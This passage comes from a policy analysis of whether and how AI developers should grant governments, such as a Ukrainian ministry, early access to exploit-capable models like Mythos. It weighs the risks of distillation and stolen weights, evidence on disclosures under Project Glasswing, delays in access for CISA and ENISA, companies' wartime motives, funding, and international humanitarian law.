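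Both could be true, since general reasoning may let a copy complete some steps but not the hardest ones. But Moonshot's next model was much better at attacking simulated networks only three months later, so if the filters held Kimi K3 back, they did so only briefly.

Developers have a fair chance of noticing distillation, because 151 million exchanges are hard to hide and far more than a team of 25 people could produce through ordinary use. However, Anthropic found that distillation can bring large gains with far fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and nobody can count the campaigns it missed. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has an interest in presenting their progress as copying.

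A developer that notices another company collecting its model's outputs for training can close the accounts and stop the collection, but it cannot make that company delete the data or the model it has already trained. The trained model lacks the original's safeguards.

### Stolen weights

A thief who took the weights would have the whole model, including its ability to write exploits, and could run it without anyone watching. There is no public evidence that this has happened to Mythos or a comparable model. Hosted access adds little to this risk, because the ministry's team would never receive the weights. The risk lies mostly with the companies that run the model, which include Amazon as well as Anthropic, since Amazon offers Mythos to approved customers on its own cloud platform.

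If the ministry ran the model on its own servers, as Ukraine would prefer, the weights would be in a country where Russia hacks government networks and fires missiles at data centres. A thief could use stolen weights in the same way as those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and pass on copies.

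### How long the head start lasts

Copying does the most damage early in the defenders' head start. Suppose attackers will have an equally good model in six months. If they steal a login in the first week and nobody notices, they get nearly six months of use they would not otherwise have had. A login stolen in the fifth month gives them a few weeks, and one stolen after the sixth month gives them nothing new. The defenders' lists also contain the most unpatched flaws in the early months.

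The length of the head start therefore matters a great deal. In July 2026 AISI compared release dates and estimated that, at cyber tasks, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months.

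People often describe this figure as how far China is behind the United States. It is a fair guide to that, because the open-weight models AISI tested were Chinese and the closed ones American. But it would miss any stronger model that a Chinese company or intelligence service keeps to itself.

AISI warned that open-weight models might not catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview's large jump in April. By July, this warning looked justified. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at these tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the leading American models, especially at writing exploits, where it never got as far as running its own code.

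By the end of the year Moonshot had closed much of that distance. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model could complete the hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and published its weights in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

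Epoch AI's estimate is slightly longer than AISI's, but the two overlap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. His method differs from AISI's because he combines results from several tests into one score.

These figures may make attackers look closer than they are. Kimi K3 completed AISI's older company-network simulation in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also finds that open-weight models soon repeat a closed model's first success but take longer to become reliable. Reliability matters to an attacker who needs to stay hidden, because repeated failures increase the risk of detection.

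When open-weight models catch up, attackers can run them cheaply. One long run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress.

### Whether a short lead is worth protecting

If anyone can download a comparable model within six months, strict limits on early access may seem pointless, because they keep the model from a hospital or a small country that would use it well, while attackers only have to wait. The security experts who wrote to the US government in June made a related argument, that the Mythos models were not unique. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) says that *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Mythos in some bug-finding tests.

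GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding some flaws, but, like Kimi K3, it failed to produce a full exploit in CAISI's tests. So in June the argument was fairly strong for models that find flaws but weak for models that exploit them.

The better reply is that defenders can do a lot in four months. Once a software company has patched a flaw and users have installed the patch, attackers can't exploit that flaw, however good their models become. Companies can often release patches within that time. Mosk cites research finding that flaws attackers were already exploiting stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after someone detected the attack. Those are emergencies, and ordinary flaws may take longer. But Mosk also finds that companies with Mythos took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, even though they were disclosing more than twice as many.

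Attackers do not seem to have gained from the extra disclosures. China's own disclosure rules could have distorted Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms, so he also looked at large firms elsewhere that lacked Mythos. Compared with those firms, the chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when its maker disclosed it still fell by about 60 percent.

The reply is weaker for the machines that run the software, because hospitals may install a patch long after its release. At the hypothetical rate used earlier for the railways, 40 percent of the flaws would still be unpatched after 90 days, when the lead would be almost over by the shortest estimate. A browser that updates itself will be safe long before then, but a hospital database may not be if someone has to take it offline to patch it.

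A lead of a few months thus justifies strict limits on a new model if defenders spend those months patching, but the case for the limits weakens as the model ages. By December 2026, refusing the ministry's team access to Mythos 5 would achieve much less than in June, because both the team and Russia could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on their own servers. Anthropic has released two stronger Mythos models since then, and refusing access to those models, or leaking them, would still make a difference.

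## Who else is affected: shared software and excluded countries

When Google filtered traffic for a Ukrainian ministry, the filtering made almost no difference to a hospital in Poland. At most, an attacker who gave up on the ministry might have picked a less protected site.

By contrast, what the ministry's team does with a flaw in the hospitals' database program affects everyone who runs that program, allies as well as enemies:

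| What the team does | Its own hospitals | An ally's port | The enemy's railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw, and everyone installs the patch | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Reports the flaw, but the port is slow to install the patch | Safe | In more danger than before | Safe |
| Repairs the hospitals' copies and tells nobody | Safe | Exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw | Exposed, including to the team's own army |

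"Safe" here only means safe from this one flaw.

The slow port is in more danger because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. People who find flaws therefore usually hold back the details. According to Anthropic, the convention is to wait until 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes out before then, about 45 days after the patch. Many organisations install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In November the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also warned that AI is shrinking the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

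If the team tells nobody, it endangers its allies, and they can't object because they don't know about the flaw. It could warn them privately, but then details of the flaw could leak from their files too.

How far the effects spread depends on how many people run the software. In July CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, was using Mythos to scan the US government's own code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). A flaw in a program that only one department runs affects only that department. In this respect such scanning resembles Microsoft's scans of Ukrainian systems in 2022. But programs written for one department often contain open-source parts that thousands of other programs also use, and a flaw in one of those parts affects the users of those programs too.

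### How Mosk measured the effect of access

The best evidence on these side effects is Mosk's study of Project Glasswing. He collected the public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 are in the CVE List, the international catalogue of disclosed flaws, and those 720 appear only in China's national database. He matched each flaw to the company whose product contained it.

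The 13 companies and organisations he counts as having access are Glasswing's 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. He compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms has ever been eligible for Mythos.

His main comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after. It measures how much more one group changed than the other, so anything that affected both equally cancels out. The average Glasswing member disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch and 116 after, about four times as many. The Chinese firms together went from 157 a month to 193, about 1.2 times as many. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a little over three.

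But most of that growth came from Microsoft and Google. Mosk's main estimate, which weights each company equally, is that access raised disclosures by about 120 percent, or roughly 36 more flaws disclosed per company per month.

The comparison is only valid if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos. That is a big assumption, because the Chinese firms are much smaller and have to follow Chinese disclosure rules. The checks are fairly reassuring. The two groups' trends did not clearly differ in the months before the partners got the model, and a test that treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier showed no effect. If China had quietly tightened its rules in April, its firms should have published fewer flaws, but they published more.

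Two other comparisons suggest a smaller effect. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and SAP, the increase was only about 40 percent. That estimate is less certain, and it covers only the first two months because some of these companies may have joined Glasswing in June. The Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, a strong public model released in February. When Mosk estimates that model's effect separately, about 60 percent is left for Mythos. This may be too low, since the partners already had Mythos in March and the method counts that month toward Opus.

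Access clearly increased disclosures, but "more than doubled" is the difference between companies that could use all of Anthropic's models and companies that could use none.

The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times. Published flaws found by the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 per company per month to 32, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. The companies don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

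### Patches, attacks and outside researchers

For outsiders, it matters more whether the companies fixed the flaws. Mosk found that they did so as quickly as before, using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers and notes when a fix comes out. He can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The groups that package Linux for users still took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in the Glasswing companies' software, even though the groups' security teams did not have Mythos.

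These figures include only disclosed flaws. The study implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 companies, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in the first month. Many of the others may not have been fixed yet.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had the most trouble. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security association, Anthropic's programme had reported 1,596 flaws by early summer to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. The disclosure convention partly explains this, since publishing details of 1,499 unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. But it also meant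 that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for what it had found.

Mosk found that, relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about 0.9 percentage points from 1.4 percent, but the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. In a separate comparison with the 26 large companies, the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

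An invented example shows how both can be true. If attackers exploit 6 of 300 disclosed flaws, the share is 2 percent. If the companies then find and disclose another 300 flaws that no attacker was using, the share falls to 1 percent, although attackers still exploit the same 6.

Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Attackers seem not to have been using most of the newly disclosed flaws. Disclosing such flaws is necessary for defenders to get ahead of attackers, but it doesn't show that they have. Any benefit might take longer than six months to appear, because attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 exploits before April.

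For bystanders, it matters more whether the extra disclosures led to more attacks. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate increase, but they do rule out a doubling. One warning sign is that the number of the companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Researchers write much of that code to demonstrate flaws, but anyone can use it against a port that hasn't patched.

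Outside researchers changed whose software they searched for flaws. Many of them are paid for each valid report. They had no access to Mythos, and after April they were competing with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had found flaws in 2024. Compared with researchers with no such history, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were no more likely to stop work altogether.

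Some companies without Mythos therefore benefited from it indirectly, because experienced people turned to their software. The benefit is probably small. Even for researchers who did most of their work on the Glasswing companies' code, the drop was about one flaw every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began before the launch.

### Why a state at war may not disclose

All 13 recipients in the study could choose what to disclose, but they had good reasons to disclose a lot. A flaw in Cisco's routers, for example, puts Cisco's customers at risk. Cisco has no use for an exploit against its own customers, and it can hardly send all of them a patch in secret.

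The ministry's team did not write the database program, it can repair the hospitals' copies without telling anyone, and its government is fighting a country that runs the same program. A military or intelligence service has even less reason to disclose flaws, since part of its job is collecting ways into other people's systems. The doubling of disclosures at Microsoft and Cisco is therefore very weak evidence of what such a recipient would do.

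The study counts only disclosed flaws, so a team that found 100 flaws, reported 60 and gave 40 to the army would look like a success. Mosk finds no sign that Chinese disclosure changed in 2026, but he acknowledges that the authorities may have withheld flaws that never reached any database, "which no public data can reveal".

A state can also require secrecy by law. China's 2021 rules require companies to report software flaws to the government and forbid sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the software's maker. A country at war could easily pass a stricter rule, and its companies and universities would have to obey it regardless of what they had promised an AI developer.

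The study is relevant to software companies in a country at war, because a Ukrainian company that makes accounting software has much the same reasons as Cisco to fix its own product and tell its customers. The study is also somewhat reassuring about the patches themselves, since more disclosures did not bring many more attacks. But that result is an average over products used worldwide. Russian intelligence might choose its targets quite differently from the attackers in these records, and an unpatched Ukrainian power company is worth more to it than to a criminal gang.

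### CISA and ENISA in the queue

Two public agencies with defensive roles had to wait for Mythos in 2026. One was CISA, which advises American banks, power plants and other operators on which security problems to deal with first. It still lacked Mythos Preview in April, when the National Security Agency was already using it. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* adds that a testing centre at the Commerce Department was reportedly evaluating the model, and that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency caused the delay.

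CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House had not yet told it how it should use the model. Two people told Reuters that by July, CISA's scans of government code had found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not find out how serious they were.

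So an agency that defends networks waited about two months longer than one that also breaks into them. This may not have been intended, but it is a poor result for a programme with a defensive purpose.

ENISA waited longer for access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. No European institution could see those findings, according to The Next Web. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament also called for ENISA to get access. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to the powers that the EU's AI Act would give the Commission from August. The Commission would then "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, he said, as quoted by IAPP, the news service of a privacy professionals' association.

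Anthropic offered ENISA access to its model after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. News reports soon listed ENISA among Glasswing's members, but an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on terms. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open point was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The US government then issued its order on 12 June.

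On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that the agency may use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received within about a week of the model's 3 September release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with the five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and ENISA's access. Washington caused part of that delay, and part came from negotiations in which ENISA also had conditions to settle. Still, how quickly OpenAI granted access suggests that the five-month delay was avoidable.

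The harm from the delay is hard to estimate. European hospitals that run Windows could install Microsoft's new patches at the same time as American ones, so they got much of the benefit. But ENISA could not use Mythos to check software that matters mainly in Europe, and it could not see which unfixed flaws European banks should worry about. European software makers may have lost out too. In Mosk's data, Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 a month before the launch to nearly 600 after June, while those of SAP, the German business-software company, rose from about 15 to 20. This comparison illustrates the concern but is weak evidence for it, because it covers only two companies and it is not public whether SAP joined Glasswing in June.

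### Countries that get no access

China and Russia are excluded entirely. Mosk points out that Anthropic's restriction works like an export control, although a private company set it. Companies with access removed about twice as many hidden flaws from their products as firms in the excluded countries did.

Excluding Chinese companies would also affect other countries, even if an American official might be content with the effect on China. Tenda and TOTOLINK sell cheap routers abroad, and the flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers. If Tenda cannot use the best model to find the flaws in its routers, attackers may use some of them in a DDoS attack on a Ukrainian ministry, and Google or Cloudflare will have to filter the traffic.

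Giving Tenda access would have risks because of China's reporting rules, but refusing access to a country's companies leaves their foreign customers less safe.

Smaller countries may lack access even if nobody decided to exclude them. *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper, says that price, infrastructure and another state's export decisions can all cut off a country's defenders, and argues that access to the best models is therefore becoming part of national cyber defence. A country without access still gets the patches that come out of Glasswing. It may be safer than before if its hospitals install them promptly, but otherwise it is left with the same old software while attackers have a growing collection of patches to study.

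Protecting Ukraine in 2022 did hardly any harm of this kind to others. Cloudflare could take on Ukrainian ministries without turning away Moldovan ones. Microsoft's signature for the Foxblade wiper was as useful to a Polish company running Defender as to a Ukrainian one. Staff time and money were limited, but protecting one country did not require leaving another unprotected.

Early access depends on excluding others, because Anthropic cannot keep Mythos from every attacker without also keeping it from many hospitals, small companies and governments.

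In one respect, early access can help outsiders more than the protective services Ukraine received in 2022. A filter that protected a ministry in Kyiv did nothing for a hospital in Warsaw. But if the ministry's team uses early access to find a flaw in a database program and reports it, hospitals in both Warsaw and Moscow get the patch too. Whether outsiders gain or lose depends mostly on whether the recipient reports what it finds.

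## Why companies helped Ukraine, and whether those reasons apply to AI access

Companies' motives for helping Ukraine in 2022 made little difference to how safe their help was. Google's traffic filtering would have kept Ukrainian ministries' sites online even if the company had only wanted good publicity. An AI developer's motives matter more, because they affect whom it trusts with a tool that can find ways into other people's systems, and how carefully it checks them first.

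### What drew companies in and what held them back

Schroeder (2025) gives the fullest account of the companies' motives in *Building the digital front line*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She used public sources, confidential interviews with executives of technology companies active in Ukraine, and roundtables with people from companies, governments and civil society. She concludes that companies helped because the moral case was clear and the work fit their business, but that poor coordination and the risk of Russian retaliation hindered them.

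Nearly everyone she interviewed from the private sector brought up moral clarity. "If you had ordered a generic villain, you would have gotten Putin," one of them said. Moral clarity also mattered inside the companies, because only a few specialists could do much of the work, and many of them were reluctant to work with a government or a military. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, made good use of the sympathy by sending more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organisations in the first month and publicly thanking those that helped. One executive said companies tried to outdo each other.

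The business reasons were more varied. Many companies already had staff and customers in Ukraine. Others hoped for contracts or a better reputation. Security companies also learnt a lot from defending against Russian hackers, and one interviewee called the access this gave them "a gold mine".

Coordination was bad at first. Companies without contacts in Kyiv struggled to find the right office. Ukrainian officials sent the same request to several companies, hoping one would answer, so some companies worked on things nobody needed any more. Dozens of company representatives said they had trouble finding out whether their help had worked.

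Companies also worried about Russian attacks on their staff, products and equipment, and most avoided projects that required a physical presence in Ukraine. But hacking was a familiar danger. "We knew the risk, we were already targeted on a daily basis," one executive said.

These are executives' accounts of their own motives, and they have an obvious reason to put the moral ones first. Schroeder also interviewed companies that helped, so her study offers little evidence about why others stayed out. Still, the early help looks like more than a sales campaign. *Ukraine one year on*, from the European think tank ECFR, reports that companies joined voluntarily and largely at their own cost. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the motives of companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to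 armies, as primarily commercial. Both accounts may be right about different companies.

### From humanitarian to military aid

How much risk a company took depended partly on what its help was for. Schroeder distinguishes four categories of aid, which shade into one another:

- humanitarian aid, such as the app Google made to warn people of air raids
- protection of critical infrastructure, such as network switches that Cisco designed to keep the power grid synchronised when Russia jammed GPS signals
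- support for the government, such as hosting its records
- military use, such as a satellite connection for an attack drone

A company could usually tell roughly where its help would go. Cisco, for example, knew its switches were going to Ukrenergo, the grid operator, whose engineers installed them in substations.

The ministry's report on the hospital database belongs in all four categories. A hospital, a power company or a tax office can use it to protect its own records, and the army can use it to stop the enemy's trains. Somebody can move the report from the first category to the last by forwarding an email, and the developer that supplied the model won't know.

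Companies found it hard to foresee military uses even of simpler products. An internal Google task force looked for products that could cause harm in Ukraine, and the company switched off its live traffic map early in the war. Yet in November 2024 Ukrainian officials said Google Maps had revealed military positions after an update, though Google could at least correct its own map.

### What the companies stood to lose

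Taking a clear moral position also cost the companies little. *Which Ties Will Bind?* (Bresnick, Luong and Curlee, 2024) studied 18 American technology companies that had supported Ukraine's war effort. None had significant economic or financial ties to Russia. Seven had some business there, and all but Cloudflare reduced or ended it soon after the invasion.

The study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured these ties by revenue, investment, suppliers, research centres and staff. Much of that information is incomplete, because companies don't announce every investment. The sample also includes only companies that helped, so it cannot show that companies with more to lose in Russia stayed away. It does show that the helpers gave up little.

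A conflict with China would be different. Apple, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, four of the 18 companies, have extensive ties to China, and Cloudflare, Google, Oracle and Cisco have notable ones. Apple and Tesla each made about a fifth of their 2022 revenue there. Bresnick and colleagues don't predict what the companies would do if China attacked Taiwan, but they warn Taiwan not to take the companies' support for granted. In 2025 CSET again warned that companies' dependence on China might make helping Taiwan a harder decision than helping Ukraine was.

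Anthropic has less to lose in China than Apple does, since it already refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies. But it relies on other companies to run its models, including Amazon, which has about a third of its suppliers in China. Anthropic also has a lot to lose in Washington. According to Just Security, in March 2026 the US Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A developer in that position has to consider how the White House will react to a foreign government's request, even if the moral case is clear.

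The risk of retaliation is a weak safeguard for a different reason. In 2022 it made companies cautious because they would suffer the consequences themselves. But if the ministry's team misuses an exploit, most of the harm falls on other users of the database program. Russia might also retaliate against the developer, for example by trying to steal its model, but intelligence services already have good reasons to try that. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore take too little care.

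### A clear victim and a lasting tool

Russia is still attacking Ukraine, so the moral case for helping is about as strong for OpenAI in 2026 as it was for Microsoft in 2022. But that doesn't make every kind of help safe. An exploit, for example, keeps working until people patch the vulnerable machines, even if the war ends or a different government takes over first.

The ministry's lead over other users would fade as open-weight models caught up, but its collection of unpatched flaws and its team's experience finding more would last longer.

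One could argue that a clear victim also justifies providing lasting tools. Western governments have given Ukraine artillery that will still work after the war, and many people think they were right to. This is a serious argument for giving Ukraine a model like Mythos, but it treats early access as military aid and does not rely on the precedent of the traffic filters and cloud storage provided in 2022. Anyone who makes it would also have to explain why a company should make a decision that governments normally make for weapons.

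The moral case may also be less clear in other wars. In a March 2022 poll that Schroeder cites, 89 percent of Americans said Russia's actions were unjustified. After helping Ukraine, a developer may get a request from a government whose war divides the developer's own staff and customers. Cloudflare could protect hospitals' websites on both sides of such a war without strengthening either army, but a developer that gave both sides a tool for writing exploits would probably make both armies more dangerous and civilians no safer.

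### What a supplier learns from old customers

Companies that already worked in Ukraine were among the most consistent helpers. The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike had tracked Russian hacking there since at least 2014. Microsoft signed an agreement in 2020 that included a $500 million investment in two data centres. These companies knew whom to call and could tell a real request from a fake one.

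That knowledge would also help an AI developer confirm that the ministry's team exists, that its accounts are secure and that it really looks after hospital systems. But the developer could learn little from past business about what the team would do with an exploit, because earlier services gave the team few chances to misuse anything. Ten years of payments for Microsoft's email, for example, show mainly that a ministry pays on time. The developer could learn more from how the ministry handled threat intelligence that other companies shared in confidence.

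Companies did consider whether they could trust Ukraine, mostly because of corruption. Several executives told Schroeder that corruption had kept their companies from working there or had made them cautious. Ukraine made progress, with officials estimating that the share of pirated and unsupported software on the country's networks fell from over 80 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2020. Unsupported software matters for AI access because a ministry running it may never get the patch for a flaw its own team has found.

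Corruption remained a concern during the war. In November 2023 the government dismissed two senior cyber officials whom anti-corruption investigators suspected of embezzling $1.7 million through software purchases between 2020 and 2022. Nobody accused them of leaking secrets, but a corrupt official with access to an exploit for an unpatched vulnerability could sell it, which would endanger people in other countries rather than just cost the state money.

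The hope of future business could worsen companies' judgement about access. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in defence technology, said that "no one would even look at a product" without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. When the product was a traffic filter, eagerness for that label only kept more sites online. An AI developer that wants it has a reason to approve the ministry's application and to be slow to close its account.

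### Speed

Schroeder considers speed the most effective part of the companies' help. In one case, the marketing chief of Ajax Systems, a security-equipment company, spoke informally with Ukrainian officials, which led to a better nationwide air-raid alert system in less than a month. Normal government purchasing would probably have taken much longer.

Acting quickly led to mistakes, but most of them wasted time and money without endangering anyone. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Fedorov's deputy, described the early coordination as chaos. Officials accepted products without properly checking whether they were useful. If a company protected the wrong website, it could stop the next day.

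If a developer approves the wrong team, the team may have working exploits by the next day, and the developer cannot take them back. That is a good reason to vet teams more slowly. But delay is also harmful, because Russia is attacking hospitals and power companies now. A two-month review would use up half of a four-month head start.

The best answer is to do most of the checking before an emergency. Much of the speed of the companies' response in 2022 came from earlier work. Fedorov had visited Silicon Valley six months before the invasion, and he said that when it began, "we had personal connections to these companies". In peacetime, a developer could similarly examine a ministry's security and agree with it on rules for reporting flaws, then grant access within days if war came. The developer would still have to check whether the war had changed anything, because a ministry that reported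 every flaw in peacetime may come under pressure from its army to keep some secret.

### Who pays when free help ends

Company representatives repeatedly told Schroeder that they could not support Ukraine forever without money from governments. SpaceX had already reached that point in 2022. The Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, a non-profit that matched companies' help with Ukrainian needs, had arranged $20 million to $30 million of assistance by May 2024. But its work slowed, partly because both it and the companies were short of funding.

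Governments took over some of the cost. The Tallinn Mechanism, through which a group of states coordinates civilian cyber aid, had raised about $210 million by the end of 2024. The IT Coalition, led by Estonia and Luxembourg, raised €1.1 billion in money and equipment for Ukraine's defence forces in 2024 and 2025. Both began in the second half of 2023, more than a year after the companies started helping.

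Free access to a model could lead to the same problem. If the ministry's team sent the model 2 billion tokens a month and got 200 million back, the input would cost $50,000 a month and the output $25,000 at Glasswing's original prices, for a total of $900,000 a year. These usage figures are invented, and OpenAI's offer to Ukraine is reportedly free, but someone would have to pay for the usage if a similar offer ended.

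The ministry could do without the model, or switch to a cheaper open-weight one. Staff may cost more than the model, because it can produce flaw reports faster than a small team can check them, and somebody has to install the patches in every hospital. If a developer pays for the model but not for this work, the ministry may end up with a long list of unfixed flaws, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

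Dependence can also make a supplier less willing to enforce its rules. *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which is mainly about Palantir's battlefield software in Ukraine, argues that governments may hesitate to restrict a system once an army relies on it. Similarly, if the ministry's team became the main defence of the country's hospitals, the developer might overlook a suspicious request because closing the account would endanger patients. Ukraine's army has reduced this kind of dependence by developing its own battlefield software, Delta.

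### When the law counts a company as part of the war

Companies helping Ukraine also worried about whether Russia could lawfully attack them. International humanitarian law, which limits what the sides in a war may do, treats a technology company's employees as civilians, so neither side may attack them. Employees lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

No treaty defines that phrase. Greipl, D’Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, apply a test that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009. Under this test, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions:

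1. It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
2. It causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
3. Its specific purpose is to support one side by harming the other.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets a separate test for buildings and servers. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that runs an army's command system might meet both conditions. But if the army's data would immediately take another route, destroying the data centre might bring no definite advantage, in which case it would remain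 a civilian object.

Filtering traffic for a hospital or a news site is therefore not direct participation, but defending a military network might be. Similarly, a company can share threat intelligence to defend civilian systems without its staff losing protection, but sharing it to defend a military target is riskier.

Finding software flaws for an army is less likely to count as direct participation in hostilities than defending the army's network. Greipl and colleagues conclude that employees who detect zero-days do not directly participate in hostilities, even if their company shares the flaws with one of the warring sides. They also compare people who develop and sell malware or zero-days with munitions workers, who contribute to the war by making weapons that others fire.

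This result may reassure an AI developer's staff, but it doesn't make early access a protective service. The law on direct participation determines whom an army may attack, based on how directly a person causes harm. Someone who makes a very dangerous tool can therefore be further from direct participation than someone who runs a harmless filter for a barracks. The reasoning that protects exploit developers also relies on comparing their work to making weapons, a comparison that a defender of early access would want to avoid.

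An engineer could still lose civilian protection from attack. If one of the developer's employees helped the army adapt an exploit to a particular railway on the night of an offensive, that work could be an integral part of the operation. The developer's property may also be less protected than its staff. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 guide to the law on cyber operations, treats a factory making software under contract for the enemy's armed forces as a military objective.

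Hosted access makes this worse for the developer. It lets the developer stop misuse, but if an army carries out an attack with a hosted model, part of the work takes place on the developer's servers. That strengthens the case that those servers contribute to military action. With a self-hosted model, the servers belong to the army. Servers in the United States would have further protection, because the United Nations Charter strictly limits the use of force against another state.

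Lawyers disagree about much of this. States and experts have not all accepted the ICRC's test, and they have no consensus on which cyber operations count as attacks. Wallace, Reeves and Powell (2021), in *Direct Participation in Hostilities in the Age of Cyber*, describe "fault lines" among the Tallinn Manual's own experts. Three disputes bear on AI access:

- Some experts think the harm condition could be too easy to meet online, where even a small disruption might count as affecting military operations.
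- Staff who defend a power company may not know whether the intruders are criminals or soldiers, which makes it hard to say that their purpose is to harm one side.
- Someone may start an automated operation that continues for days. Many lawyers would say that this person regains protection once they no longer control it, but an AI agent that asks its user for occasional decisions would make that moment hard to identify.

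The rules may become clearer. ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) lists the military use of civilian systems among the issues that need closer study. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) said in July that guidance based on consultations with more than 100 states was forthcoming. Meanwhile, an army that is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. Schroeder points out that in practice Russia decides what it treats as a target, whatever Western governments say.

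Companies can reduce the danger to others by separating the systems that armies use from those that civilians use, as far as possible, as *From hackers to tech companies* advises (Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues, 2025). SpaceX, for example, has a separate network for governments, Starshield. If an AI developer serves an army and a hospital from the same data centre, an attack aimed at the army's work could also cut off the hospital.

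### Who should choose the recipients

The law on armed conflict doesn't specify which governments a developer should help. In April 2026 Anthropic made that choice for Mythos Preview largely by itself. No public body had agreed to its criteria, and a ministry that Anthropic turned away had no independent body to appeal to. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start that "leaves too much to individual companies' judgment", and notes that European allies questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their security.

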